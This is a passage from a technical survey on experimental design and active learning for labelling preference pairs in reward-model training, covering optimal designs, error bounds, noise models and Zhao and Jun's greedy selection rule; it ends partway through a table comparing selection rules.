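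The bound does not limit errors in a direction along which the labelled pairs never vary, such as the trade-off between correctness and length in the earlier example, where the two always rose together. Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to this case by adding a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ and a term λB² under the square root, where B is the greatest length θ may have. The new bound still allows an error of order B in that direction however many labels there are, which the limit on θ already implied. A policy that relies on the estimate in that direction can perform badly.

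This cannot happen if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is at least some κ > 0, because the Euclidean error in the weights is then at most 1/√κ times the bound above. Ge and colleagues interpret Zhu and colleagues' result as guaranteeing recovery of the weights only under this condition. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) points out that a designer can check such a condition without an estimate of θ.

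For a single new pair, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the error in its gap is at most √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) times the bound. So zᵀΣ⁻¹z measures how poorly the labelled pairs cover z.

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 near-tied pairs. In 990 of them the responses differ only by one unit of length, and in the other ten only by one unit of correctness. If the developer labels pairs at random, zᵀΣ⁻¹z is 1.01 for a length pair and 100 for a correctness pair. The variance of an estimated gap is about 4zᵀΣ⁻¹z/n, so the developer needs 10,000 labels to reduce the standard error of the correctness gap to 0.2. If half the labels go to correctness pairs, the developer needs 200, with about ten people labelling each correctness pair.

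*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which only one question in the pool reveals a certain feature. The paper's error bound for uniform sampling grows with the number of questions, while its bound for a well-chosen design does not.

### The information in one label

Let y be 1 if the labeller prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that y is 1. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is (y − p)z. Since y − p has mean zero and variance p(1 − p), the expected outer product of this gradient with itself is

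p(1 − p) zzᵀ,

which is the Fisher information of one comparison. Information adds up over independent labels, and with many labels the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

A larger feature difference increases zzᵀ, but it usually also widens the gap, which makes the label more predictable and reduces p(1 − p). With a single weight θ, the information is p(1 − p)z², which equals p(1 − p) × gap²/θ².

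| Gap | Better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information about θ (× 1/θ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives gap × tanh(gap/2) = 2, which puts the peak at a gap of about 2.4. If each correct step in a proof adds 0.8 to the reward, the best comparison is between proofs three correct steps apart. One such label is as informative as 3.2 labels on proofs one step apart. A tie is useless here because there is only one feature, and tied responses have the same value for it.

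With several features, tied responses can be very different. Suppose correctness and clarity have equal weights, and one response is two units more correct while the other is two units clearer. The gap is zero, p(1 − p) is at its maximum, and z is large. The label helps show which quality matters more to people. Near-ties are therefore the best choice when the size of the feature difference is fixed and the developer wants to know how features trade off against each other. But exact ties give no information about the overall scale of the rewards, because θᵀ(zzᵀ)θ is the squared gap, which is zero for a tie. A developer who needs calibrated probabilities should also include some lopsided pairs.

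However, p depends on θ, which the labels are supposed to reveal. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) cites a 2008 result by Graßhoff and Schwabe that the best Bradley–Terry design can depend strongly on the unknown rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the terms that depend on θ with a lower bound. The bound is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which design is best, and the designer can work with zzᵀ alone.

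### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

A design gives each pair in the pool a share of the labels. Let Σ now be the average of zzᵀ weighted by these shares. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of Σ, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for θ. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀΣ⁻¹z in the pool, which makes the worst-covered pair as well covered as possible.

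Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same designs solve both problems, and that the largest zᵀΣ⁻¹z is then exactly d. No design can make the largest value smaller than d, because the average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z, weighted by the shares, is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is d, and the largest value cannot be below the average. In the pool of length and correctness pairs, splitting the labels equally gives a value of 2 for every pair, which is optimal for two features.

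By the same identity, the average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over the pool is also d under random sampling from the pool. In the example, the gap variance averaged over the pool is 8/n for both random sampling and the optimal design. The design only moves precision from the common pairs to the rare ones. A developer who cares about the average over the pool should minimise that average directly. In the example, this means giving about 9% of the labels to correctness pairs, which lowers the average to 4.8/n.

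Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, compute the design with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Give every pair an equal share and compute Σ.
2. Find the pair with the largest zᵀΣ⁻¹z, and call this value g.
3. Multiply all shares by 1 − s and add s to that pair's share. The value of s that increases the determinant most is (g/d − 1)/(g − 1).
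4. Update Σ and repeat from step 2 until g is close enough to d.
5. Multiply the shares by the labelling budget and round up to whole labels.

In the example, the first step finds a correctness pair with g = 100, so s is 49/99. This raises the share of correctness pairs from 1% to exactly 50%, and the algorithm can stop. Larger pools with many features take many more steps.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a greedy variant of this method, which at each step picks the pair that the previous ones cover worst. It uses only the pairs' features, so a developer can run it before collecting any labels.

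The theorem guarantees an optimal design with at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, and rounding each pair's share up to a whole number of labels can add that many labels to the budget. This limit is 666 for 36 features but 8.4 million for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) cites a method for pools too large to list. It uses only d pairs, but may leave the uncertainty about the worst-covered pair in the pool a factor of order √d above the optimum.

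### Three designs for preference data

Mukherjee and colleagues' method, Dope (D-optimal preference elicitation), minimises the largest prediction error over a pool of questions, each with K candidate answers. Scheid and colleagues start from regret, defined as the true reward lost by following the estimated reward on the worst prompt in the pool. Both objectives lead to a D-optimal design.

Han, Goyal and Ma use a different criterion, aimed at the policy that DPO produces. For linear rewards, it is proportional to the average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over pairs of responses drawn from the ideal trained policy. This resembles the design that gave 9% of the labels to correctness pairs, except that it averages over responses that policy would write. The ideal policy isn't known in advance, so the practical version uses the starting policy instead. They prove that this is nearly optimal if the two policies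 are close enough, which is least likely when training is meant to change the model a lot.

For pairs, Mukherjee and colleagues show that the squared gap error on the worst pair is at most of order d²/n, so the error itself is at most of order d/√n. Scheid and colleagues bound the regret at the same order, apart from logarithmic factors, and prove that no method can improve on this order in the worst case. However, the constants in their upper and lower bounds are far apart. With 100 features and 10,000 labels, the upper bound is about 75 and the lower bound is 0.0017, while their assumptions already limit regret to 2. The upper bound falls below 2 only after about 33 million labels.

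Han, Goyal and Ma prove upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall that are both proportional to their criterion divided by n. This is good evidence that their criterion is the right quantity to minimise, at least when the two bounds have similar constants. The constants depend on the range of the rewards, so the evidence is weaker when many pairs are lopsided.

Scheid and colleagues report no experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions from each of two datasets, with simulated labels.

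| Dataset | Features | Answers per question | Labels with Dope | Labels with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 100 | 5 | 150 rankings | 500 rankings |
| Anthropic | 36 | 2 | 300 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |

In each row, both methods reach the same ranking error. The labels came from a linear reward fitted to the dataset, so the model was correct by construction. The ranking error also covered the same questions that Dope could choose from. The saving in labels could be much smaller on new prompts and with real labellers.

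On simulated data with 12 features, Han, Goyal and Ma's design made the policy's shortfall 4% to 44% smaller than Dope did, depending on the budget. On film reviews, 175 comparisons chosen by the design from a pool of 1,000 gave GPT-2-large a better trade-off between sentiment score and drift from the starting model than the first 175 did. A 2.8-billion-parameter assistant had higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4.1, with datasets of about 80,000 and 96,000 pairs chosen by the design than with arbitrary ones of the same size. Both language-model tests compared the design with arbitrary selection, not Dope, so the evidence for the new criterion over D-optimality comes only from the simulation.

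### The curvature constant

The constant γ plays the same role as the curvature constant c in the earlier bound on gap errors. The error bound from Zhu and colleagues is proportional to 1/γ, which is 4 if every pair is a tie and about 400 if gaps can reach 6. If the largest possible gap rises from 0 to 6, keeping the same bound takes about 10,000 times as many labels. For large gaps, each further unit multiplies 1/γ by nearly e, so the bound grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

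Mukherjee et al. and Scheid et al. avoid the problem by assuming that the features and the weights each have length at most 1, so no gap exceeds 2 and p(1 − p) stays above 0.1. But this means no response can be preferred to another more than 88% of the time, which is unrealistic when one of the two is garbled.

Part of the penalty comes from the proofs, which treat every pair as if it were as lopsided as the worst one. Zhao and Jun instead use a confidence interval, published by Jun and colleagues in 2021, that gives each pair its own p(1 − p). If H is the total Fisher information of the labels and t is the number of different pairs labelled, the estimated gap of a pair is within

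2.4 × √(zᵀH⁻¹z) × √(log(2(2 + t)/δ))

of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The worst-case constant has gone, but the interval is valid only once zᵀH⁻¹z is very small for every labelled pair. With ten features, 1,000 different pairs and 95% confidence, this takes at least 71,000 labels, and more if the pairs are lopsided.

The rest of the penalty is real, because labels on very lopsided pairs carry little information however we analyse them. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that the exponential dependence on reward scale was a weakness of earlier online algorithms themselves, not just of their proofs. It presents SE-POPO, the first algorithm whose label complexity avoids this dependence, disproving other researchers' conjecture that it was unavoidable. SE-POPO explores as labels arrive, so it can't be used to choose all the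 pairs in advance. A developer who has to do that can still include responses of intermediate quality, which split a large gap into smaller steps.

### Ranking several responses at once

Labellers can also rank K responses to a prompt instead of choosing between two. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeller picks the best of the remaining responses. At each stage, the probability of picking response A is proportional to e^r(A).

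A developer can fit the rewards to whole rankings, or split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and use the ordinary logistic loss. The InstructGPT developers split them. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge at the same √(d/n) rate, where n is the number of rankings. Their bound for whole rankings has an extra factor of K², which they attribute to a loose proof. With enough data, fitting whole rankings is more efficient, because splitting treats the pairs from one ranking as independent. In their simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, fitting whole rankings gave smaller errors than splitting them as the data grew, and the advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4.

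The size of the advantage can be calculated exactly when all K responses are equally good and each has its own reward.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Independent labels with the same information | Extra rankings needed after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% |

The third column equals 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K), assuming that the independent labels are spread evenly over the same pairs. A ranking of nine responses is therefore worth about 12 independent comparisons, although it orders 36 pairs.

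Whether ranking saves work depends on whether labellers spend more time reading or comparing. Ranking nine responses means reading nine texts, whereas 12 separate comparisons can mean reading 24. But sorting nine responses can take 19 or more pairwise decisions, and the 24 texts could come from 12 different prompts, which would help the reward model generalise. Zhu and colleagues also cite advice that people should not rank more than seven options at once.

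The developer can also use D-optimal design to choose which sets of responses to rank, but a hundred responses contain 3.9 million sets of four, compared with 4,950 pairs. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) uses a randomised version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm that finds good sets without listing every possible set.

### What a fixed design ignores

A fixed design does not change as labels arrive, so if the first few hundred labels settle the order of some pairs, it still collects more labels for them. D-optimal and G-optimal designs depend only on how uncertain each gap is, whereas adaptive methods can also use how close the estimated gap is to zero. However, Mukherjee and colleagues tried a more adaptive version of Dope and saw no benefit for pairs.

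Ignoring p(1 − p) also biases these designs towards extreme pairs. With a single weight, the D-optimal design assigns every label to the pair with the largest feature difference. If that pair has a gap of 6, each label gives about a fifth as much information as a label on a pair with a gap of 2.4. The risk is probably greatest when the pool contains garbled or odd responses, since their features are likely to be unusual.

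The pool also has to be complete before the developer starts choosing pairs. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time and the developer has to pick a pair from each immediately, no method can guarantee a small regret on every prompt, because the last prompt may depend on a feature that did not vary in any of the earlier ones.

For language models, the theory's most serious limitation is that it assumes fixed features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the InstructGPT developers kept training the features along with the reward. Pairs that cover the initial features well may therefore cover the final ones badly. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good these linear approximations are for deep networks. If a design concentrates its labels on a few extreme pairs, researchers may also miss that a linear reward fits badly elsewhere.

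Adding some random pairs helps protect against these problems and weakens the design only a little. If a fifth of the budget goes to random pairs and the rest follows the design, the largest zᵀΣ⁻¹z rises by at most 25%.

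## Choosing each pair from earlier answers

A learner that chooses each pair or batch after seeing the earlier labels can stop requesting labels for pairs whose order is already settled, which a fixed design cannot do. The number of labels saved depends mainly on how noisy the labels are, and is very large when there is no noise.

### Halving the set of possible rewards

Suppose the reward is w times correctness plus 1 − w times clarity, and labellers never make mistakes. If response A is a units more correct and response B is b units clearer, A wins exactly when w is above b/(a + b). A pair with a = b therefore tests whether w is above 0.5. If A wins, the learner can next pick a pair with b = 3a to test whether w is above 0.75. Each answer to a pair chosen this way halves the range of possible values for w, so ten answers narrow it to about 0.001.

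Choosing pairs at random takes far more labels, about 2,000 to reach the same width if the thresholds b/(a + b) are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the later pairs have thresholds outside the remaining interval, so the learner could have predicted their labels.

The set of rewards that agree with every label so far is called the version space. Ge and colleagues give a halving algorithm for m weights that are non-negative and add up to one. Each label shows on which side of a plane the true weights lie, and the learner works along one axis at a time. It picks a pair whose plane cuts the version space through the middle of that axis, and discards the half that the label rules out. It moves to the next axis when the remaining width is at most 2ε/√(m − 1). After m − 1 axes, the weights lie in a small cube whose centre is within ε of them. The number of labels is of order

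m log(√m / ε).

With m = 10 and ε = 0.01, the target width is 0.0067. The version space starts with a width of at most 1.41, so eight halvings are enough for each of the nine axes, or 72 labels in total. Halving ε again takes only nine more labels.

The algorithm needs pairs with specific feature differences, so someone has to find or write responses that have them. Ge and colleagues allow each cut to miss the middle by up to a tenth of the width, so each cut removes at least 40% of the width instead of half, and the example takes about 100 labels. Even this tolerance may be unrealistic for text, because writers can't easily adjust correctness and clarity by exact amounts. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) presents a method that constructs the most informative pair in a continuous space, with tests on synthetic preferences, text summaries and robot control settings.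 When the responses come from a fixed dataset, the method uses approximations instead.

### Ranking a list of items

Ranking n items with no information about how they are related takes about n log₂ n comparisons, as in ordinary sorting. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, show that using known features can greatly reduce this number. They place the items at known points in d dimensions and assume that a person ranks them by distance from an unknown ideal point, a model that includes linear rewards as a special case.

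For 1,000 items there are about 2^8,530 possible orders, but only about 2^37 of them are consistent with an ideal point in two dimensions. Since a label provides at most one bit, finding the right order takes at least about 37 labels instead of 8,530. For n items in d dimensions, the minimum is roughly 2d log₂ n.

Their algorithm adds the items one at a time in random order. Before comparing a new item with an earlier one, it checks whether previous labels imply the answer, and requests a label only if they don't. After k items have been ranked, the chance that a given comparison needs a label falls as 1/k². The number of new labels needed for the next item is therefore roughly proportional to 1/k, and the total is of order d log n. In simulations with 100 items and between one and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never requested more than twice the theoretical minimum number of labels.

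This is an average over the possible rankings. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the items require at least n − 1 labels.

Jamieson and Nowak show that a learner that picks pairs at random needs almost all of them to determine the ranking. In ten dimensions, it needs at least 93% of all pairs for an even chance of success. Adaptive selection has such a large advantage here because the ranking must be exactly right. The noise-free bound for passive sampling was of order m/ε labels for a pair-prediction error of ε. An exact ranking of n items requires ε to be below about 2/n², which makes that bound larger than the number of pairs. A developer who can tolerate a 5% error gains much less from choosing pairs adaptively.

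The paper also allows for wrong labels, as long as each label is correct with a fixed probability above one half. If repeated labels are independent, a majority vote on each open comparison is enough, and the total number of labels grows as d log² n. If the same person would simply repeat the same mistake, the learner can compare both items with others that probably lie between them. On human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, this second method used 14.5% of the pairs when the sounds were mapped in two dimensions. The resulting order disagreed with 31% of the judgements, compared with 23% for the map. However, the map had been fitted to the full set of judgements, and the 14.5% doesn't include the labels needed to build it.

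Ailon (2012), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, makes no assumptions about features or noise. Each pair has one fixed label, and the labels may be inconsistent, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The goal is an order that disagrees with as few of all the pairs' labels as possible. If the best order disagrees with C* of them, the algorithm finds one that disagrees with at most about (1 + ε)C*, using on the order of

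n log⁵ n / ε⁶

labels. It starts with the sorting method QuickSort, moves single items when a sample of labels suggests an improvement, and repeatedly splits the list into an upper and a lower part. It stops splitting a block when the labels inside it are so inconsistent that every order has many disagreements. A random sample is good enough there, because a small error hardly matters next to the unavoidable ones. Pairs in different blocks need no further labels.

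Uniform sampling lacks this guarantee. According to Ailon, labelling about n log n / μ² randomly chosen pairs is enough to find an order with at most μn² more disagreements than the best one. This is good enough if the labels are very inconsistent. But if the best order has few disagreements, μ has to be of order 1/n to keep each item within a few places of its correct position, and the number of labels given by the bound then exceeds the total number of pairs.

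"Near-optimal" refers only to how the number of comparisons grows with n. Even with ε close to 1 and the unknown constant set to 1, n log⁵ n is smaller than the total number of pairs only when there are more than about a million items.

For noisy comparisons without features, *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) compares how many comparisons passive and active sampling need to find the top k of n items. An item's score is its average chance of beating another item. Passive sampling needs about n log n comparisons divided by the squared difference between the scores of the items ranked k and k + 1. If neighbouring scores are 1/n apart, this is of order n³, ignoring the logarithm. An active learner can reduce this to about n² because it stops testing items that are clearly above or below the cut-off. An item j places from the cut-off needs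 only about (n/j)² comparisons, and the total over all items is of order n².

### What noise does to halving

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the halving algorithm keeps choosing the pairs that labellers judge least reliably. As the version space shrinks, the two responses in each chosen pair get closer to equal reward, so their labels get closer to random.

Ge and colleagues handle noise by labelling each chosen pair T times. If the majority is clear, the learner halves the version space as before. If it is not, the true weights are probably close to that plane, and the learner moves on to the next axis. T has to be large enough to detect a preference probability of p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)), where F is the function that turns reward gaps into probabilities. For the logistic function, p₀ exceeds one half by only about ε/(4√(m − 1)). The number of repeats is inversely proportional to the square of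 that margin:

1/(p₀ − 1/2)² ≈ 16(m − 1)/ε².

With m = 10 and ε = 0.01 this is 1.44 million, before a further factor for confidence.

The paper's theorem gives the total as this quantity times log(1/δ). Its proof, however, multiplies the repeats by the number of halving steps, which the statement omits. The full count is of order

(m²/ε²) × log(√m/ε) × log(K/δ),

where K is the number of halving steps. With 95% confidence and the constants from the proof, the 72 noise-free labels become about 3 billion.

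For the logistic model, the passive bound from Zhu and colleagues grows as m/ε² when the features vary well in every direction. This is lower than the active bound from Ge and colleagues by a factor of m and the logarithms, so their conclusion that the active bound is much better does not follow for this model. If the ten features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, random pairs reach a root-mean-square error of 0.01 with about 2.2 million labels.

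A better adaptive rule could not restore the logarithmic count. A label's Fisher information is at most a quarter of zzᵀ, where z is the pair's feature difference, and z has a limited length. Total information therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of labels, n, and the error in the weights cannot fall faster than 1/√n. Even with the most informative pairs, the example would need roughly 300,000 labels, about a seventh of the number needed with random pairs. Choosing pairs in advance could achieve most of this reduction, since no gap in the example exceeds 1.

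### Noise that allows a faster rate

Halving remains efficient if labels are as reliable near a tie as elsewhere. Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2016), in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, assume every label is wrong with the same probability ρ, which is below one half. They split a problem with d weights into d − 1 two-dimensional ones. In each, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible directions of the weights and picks the question that divides this probability in half. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each direction that agrees with the answer by 2(1 − ρ) and the probability of every other direction by 2ρ. If 20% of labels are wrong, these factors are 1.6 and 0.4.

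The total number of labels is of order d(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)). Repeating each question and taking a majority vote requires more labels because it ignores the margin of each vote. At a 20% error rate, each label provides at most 0.28 bits of information, so noise multiplies the minimum number of labels by only about 3.6. This noise model suits labellers who occasionally click the wrong button, but not those who are unsure because the two responses are about equally good.

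*Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov Noise* (Zhang and Li, 2021) gives rates for noise that varies between examples. Here ε is the excess error rate, how much more often a linear rule disagrees with new labels than the true rule does.

| Noise near a tie | Passive labels | Active labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with probability at most η < 1/2 | d / ((1 − 2η)ε) | d / (1 − 2η)² × a power of log(1/ε) |
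| Tsybakov condition with exponent α | d / ε^(2−α) | d / ε^(2−2α) |
| Logistic, small gaps evenly spread (α = 1/2) | d / ε^1.5 | d / ε |

These rates leave out constants and some logarithms, and they require well-spread features. The first row covers a Bradley–Terry pool without near-ties. If every gap is at least 0.1, labels are wrong at most 47.5% of the time and 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 400. This factor is large, but it doesn't grow as the required error shrinks.

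In the last row, reaching an excess error of 1% takes on the order of 1,000d passive labels or 100d active ones. For evenly spread gaps, the excess error is proportional to the square of the pair-prediction error, so halving the pair-prediction error takes eight times as many passive labels but four times as many active ones.

There are two reasons to expect less in practice. First, the passive rate has to hold for any noise that meets the condition, so the learner cannot exploit the logistic formula. A passive learner that correctly assumes the Bradley–Terry model can also halve its pair-prediction error with about four times the labels, if its gap errors are spread evenly. Second, the algorithms with the active rates above directly minimise the number of disagreements with the labels, which is intractable in general. Zhang and Li give an efficient algorithm, but its bound for logistic noise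 is of order d/ε², worse than the passive rate.

### Ordering every pair in a pool

Zhao and Jun's theory is the most relevant to a developer with a fixed pool of pairs. They assume a linear reward and require the reward model to order every pair in the pool correctly with probability 1 − δ. In their analysis, the number of labels needed depends on the reward gaps in the particular pool. Worst-case results do not take these gaps into account, including the d/√n lower bound on regret that both Scheid and colleagues and *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* prove.

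Suppose first that the learner knows the true weights θ*. The order of a pair is safe once the half-width of its confidence interval is smaller than its gap. The best way to share out the labels therefore minimises the largest value, over the pool, of

zᵀH⁻¹z / (θ*·z)²,

where H is the average Fisher information of the labelled pairs. The smallest achievable value is called ρ*, and the number of labels needed is proportional to it. G-optimal design looks only at the numerator. Dividing by the squared gap means that a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs an interval ten times narrower than one with a gap of 1, which takes about 100 times as much information. That information does not have to come from labels on the near-tie itself. Another pair that varies in the same direction, and by more, may supply it faster.

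Since the true weights are unknown, the algorithm estimates them in rounds:

1. Label a warm-up batch chosen by G-optimal design, and fit a first estimate of the weights.
2. Put every pair on the active list and set the precision to 1.
3. Use the latest estimate to find the cheapest design that measures the gap of every active pair to within the precision. Label the chosen pairs and fit the model to this round's labels only.
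4. Remove each pair whose estimated gap is larger than the precision.
5. Halve the precision and repeat from step 3 until the list is empty.
6. Label all the pairs from step 3 again, the same number of times, and fit the final model to these fresh labels.

With high probability, every estimated gap in a round is off by at most the precision. The pairs removed in step 4 are therefore in the right order, and every pair whose true gap is more than twice the precision is removed. If the smallest gap in the pool is 0.1, the list is empty after at most six rounds. A developer who doesn't care about gaps below 0.4 could stop at a precision of 0.2, when every pair with a larger gap has been resolved.

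Step 6 roughly doubles the number of labels collected in the rounds, but it is needed because the confidence bound holds only if the pairs were chosen independently of the labels used for fitting. Each round satisfies this on its own, but the pooled labels don't. A pair whose first labels happen to overstate the gap leaves the list early and keeps the exaggerated estimate, whereas a pair whose first labels understate it gets more labels that can correct the error. The developer also wants one model for the whole pool, while each round produces a different model that is reliable only for the pairs removed in that round.

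### How close the count is to the minimum

The leading term of the label bound is ρ* times the number of rounds and a logarithm. Zhao and Jun compare it with a lower bound for every method that meets the same goal. Any such method has to distinguish the true weights from all alternatives that would reverse at least one pair, and some of these alternatives predict almost the same labels. If no true gap exceeds B, the expected number of labels is at least

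8 × σ(B)(1 − σ(B)) × ρ* × ln(1/(2.4δ)).

The product of the first two factors is 1.6 for B = 1 and 0.02 for B = 6. The leading term is therefore close to optimal, up to logarithms and constants, when gaps are moderate, but the two bounds could be far apart when gaps are very large.

The other terms in the upper bound have no matching lower bound, and they can be much larger than the leading term. They account for the labels needed before the confidence interval becomes valid. For 100 pairs with 15 features, gaps of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the formula for the warm-up alone gives more than six million labels. The formula also requires a known lower limit on p(1 − p) over the pool, where p is the probability that the first response wins.

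*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* gives a related bound of order d²/Δ² labels, where Δ measures how far the best response is ahead of the others. Its method is designed to choose good responses, so it does not need to rank the worse ones.

### The greedy rule

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule for practical use. After each label, it computes

half-width of the confidence interval − size of the estimated gap

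for every pair, and picks the pair with the highest value. This is the amount by which the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. A negative value means that the order is already settled.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

In this invented example, a rule that labels the widest interval picks pair A, whose order is no longer in doubt. Uncertainty sampling picks B, which has the smallest estimated gap. The greedy rule picks C, because its interval extends furthest past zero. With few labels, all the intervals are wide and the greedy rule behaves much like an optimal design. Later, it concentrates on near-ties.

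To show how many labels this can save, Zhao and Jun use d pairs that each depend on a different feature. One pair has a gap of ε and the others have a gap of 1. A rule based only on interval width labels all the pairs about equally often until the near-tie is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the width rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the constants from the proof and 95% confidence, the numbers are about 9.7 million and 170,000, a similar ratio.

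The saving is this large because near-ties are rare in the example. If half of the 100 pairs had a gap of 0.1, the greedy rule would need only about 2.2 times fewer labels, because most of the labels would be unavoidable. The saving also depends on the goal being to order the pairs. If a developer wants to estimate every gap to the same precision, where the interval lies doesn't matter, and the labels are useful mainly for estimating p(1 − p). This may be why Mukherjee and colleagues saw no benefit from a more adaptive version of their D-optimal method.

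Unlike the algorithm with rounds, the greedy rule has no general guarantee. It fits its final model to the labels it selected, without a fresh pass, so the confidence intervals it relies on are only approximate.

Whether near-ties are worth labelling also depends on how people answer them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels on near-ties are noisy but still follow the model's probabilities. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* treats such comparisons as inherently unreliable, and its method selects informative pairs that people can also answer with confidence. If labellers guess carelessly when two responses look alike, the greedy rule will overestimate the value of the pairs it selects.

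### Tests of the two algorithms

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset against random sampling, uncertainty sampling, selective sampling, D-optimal design and a rule that picks the pair with the widest confidence interval. They used a frozen small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, to turn each response into features, and trained only a linear reward on top. Each method chose pairs in batches of 50, and the results were averaged over 50 runs with different random splits into training and test data.

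The greedy rule was consistently the most accurate on held-out pairs. D-optimal design did well early on but then stalled. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first and later almost caught up with the greedy rule. These results fit the theory, since the greedy rule combines the width used in D-optimal design with the small gaps used in uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling's slow start also fits Mussmann and Liang's finding that it does badly from a small starting set.

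In a second test, the trained rewards picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. The responses came from another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule's improvement over an alternative was measured as a percentage of that alternative's gain over a random pick. If random picks score 1.0 on average, the alternative 2.0 and the greedy rule 2.1, the improvement is 10%. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at all three labelling budgets under both scoring models. Its lead was smallest over D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

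The lead was largest over selective sampling, but that comparison is less informative. Selective sampling went through the pairs in random order and took the first one whose lower confidence limit for the gap was below 0.1. Every gap was calculated as the chosen response minus the rejected one, so the rule indirectly used the label before requesting it. It was therefore more likely to pick pairs whose labels contradicted the current model, and in a noisy dataset many of those labels are probably mistakes.

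The algorithm with rounds was tested only on synthetic data, using 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty easy pairs had gaps between 0.61 and 1, and forty hard pairs had gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09. The hard pairs also had small feature differences, which all varied in one shared direction apart from the part that determined the reward. At about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, the estimated interval excluded zero for more pairs with this algorithm than with any alternative. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest. It used most of its labels on the hard pairs, so many easy pairs kept wide intervals.

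This pool suits the algorithm. The measure does too, because a pair can be in the right order long before its interval excludes zero. Unlike the version in the theorems, the tested version used 75 warm-up labels instead of millions, and refitted the model to all the labels collected so far. The results therefore support weighting uncertainty by the inverse gap, but they don't test the guarantee.

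Freezing the features makes the problem much easier than ordinary reward-model training. A linear model has a convex training problem, and a matrix formula gives its confidence widths. Each pair's feature difference also stays the same between batches. In full training the features keep changing, so a settled pair can become uncertain again. Zhao and Jun froze the network to separate the effect of choosing pairs from these changes, so their tests cannot measure how much of the advantage would remain in full training.

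## Estimating uncertainty in neural reward models

The matrix formula for confidence widths does not apply when all of a neural network's weights are being trained. Developers instead keep several reward models that fit the labels so far and measure how much their predictions differ on a new pair. They usually use an ensemble, made by training the same network several times from different starting weights or on different samples of the labels.

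### Noise in the answer and ignorance of the reward

A reward model's prediction of a label can be uncertain for two reasons. The uncertainty is aleatoric when the two responses are about equally good, so that people's answers would vary even if the model's reward estimates were accurate. It is epistemic when one response is clearly better but the model has not yet learned which, and only this kind of uncertainty shrinks with more labels.

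Suppose an ensemble has two members, each equally likely to be right. If both predict a 50% chance that the labeller prefers A, the labeller's answer gives no information about which member is right, because their predictions are identical. If one instead predicts 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but if the labeller picks A, the probability that the second member is right rises from 50% to 90%.

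Entropy puts a number on this. A prediction p has entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%. The expected information in the answer is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction).

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the noise that would remain if the learner knew which member was right. If both members predict 50%, the information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

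### How the main rules score a pair

The table compares four selection rules on pairs scored by a two-member ensemble. A higher score makes a rule more likely to pick the pair.

| Predictions | Volume removal | Variance of votes | Variance of probabilities | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
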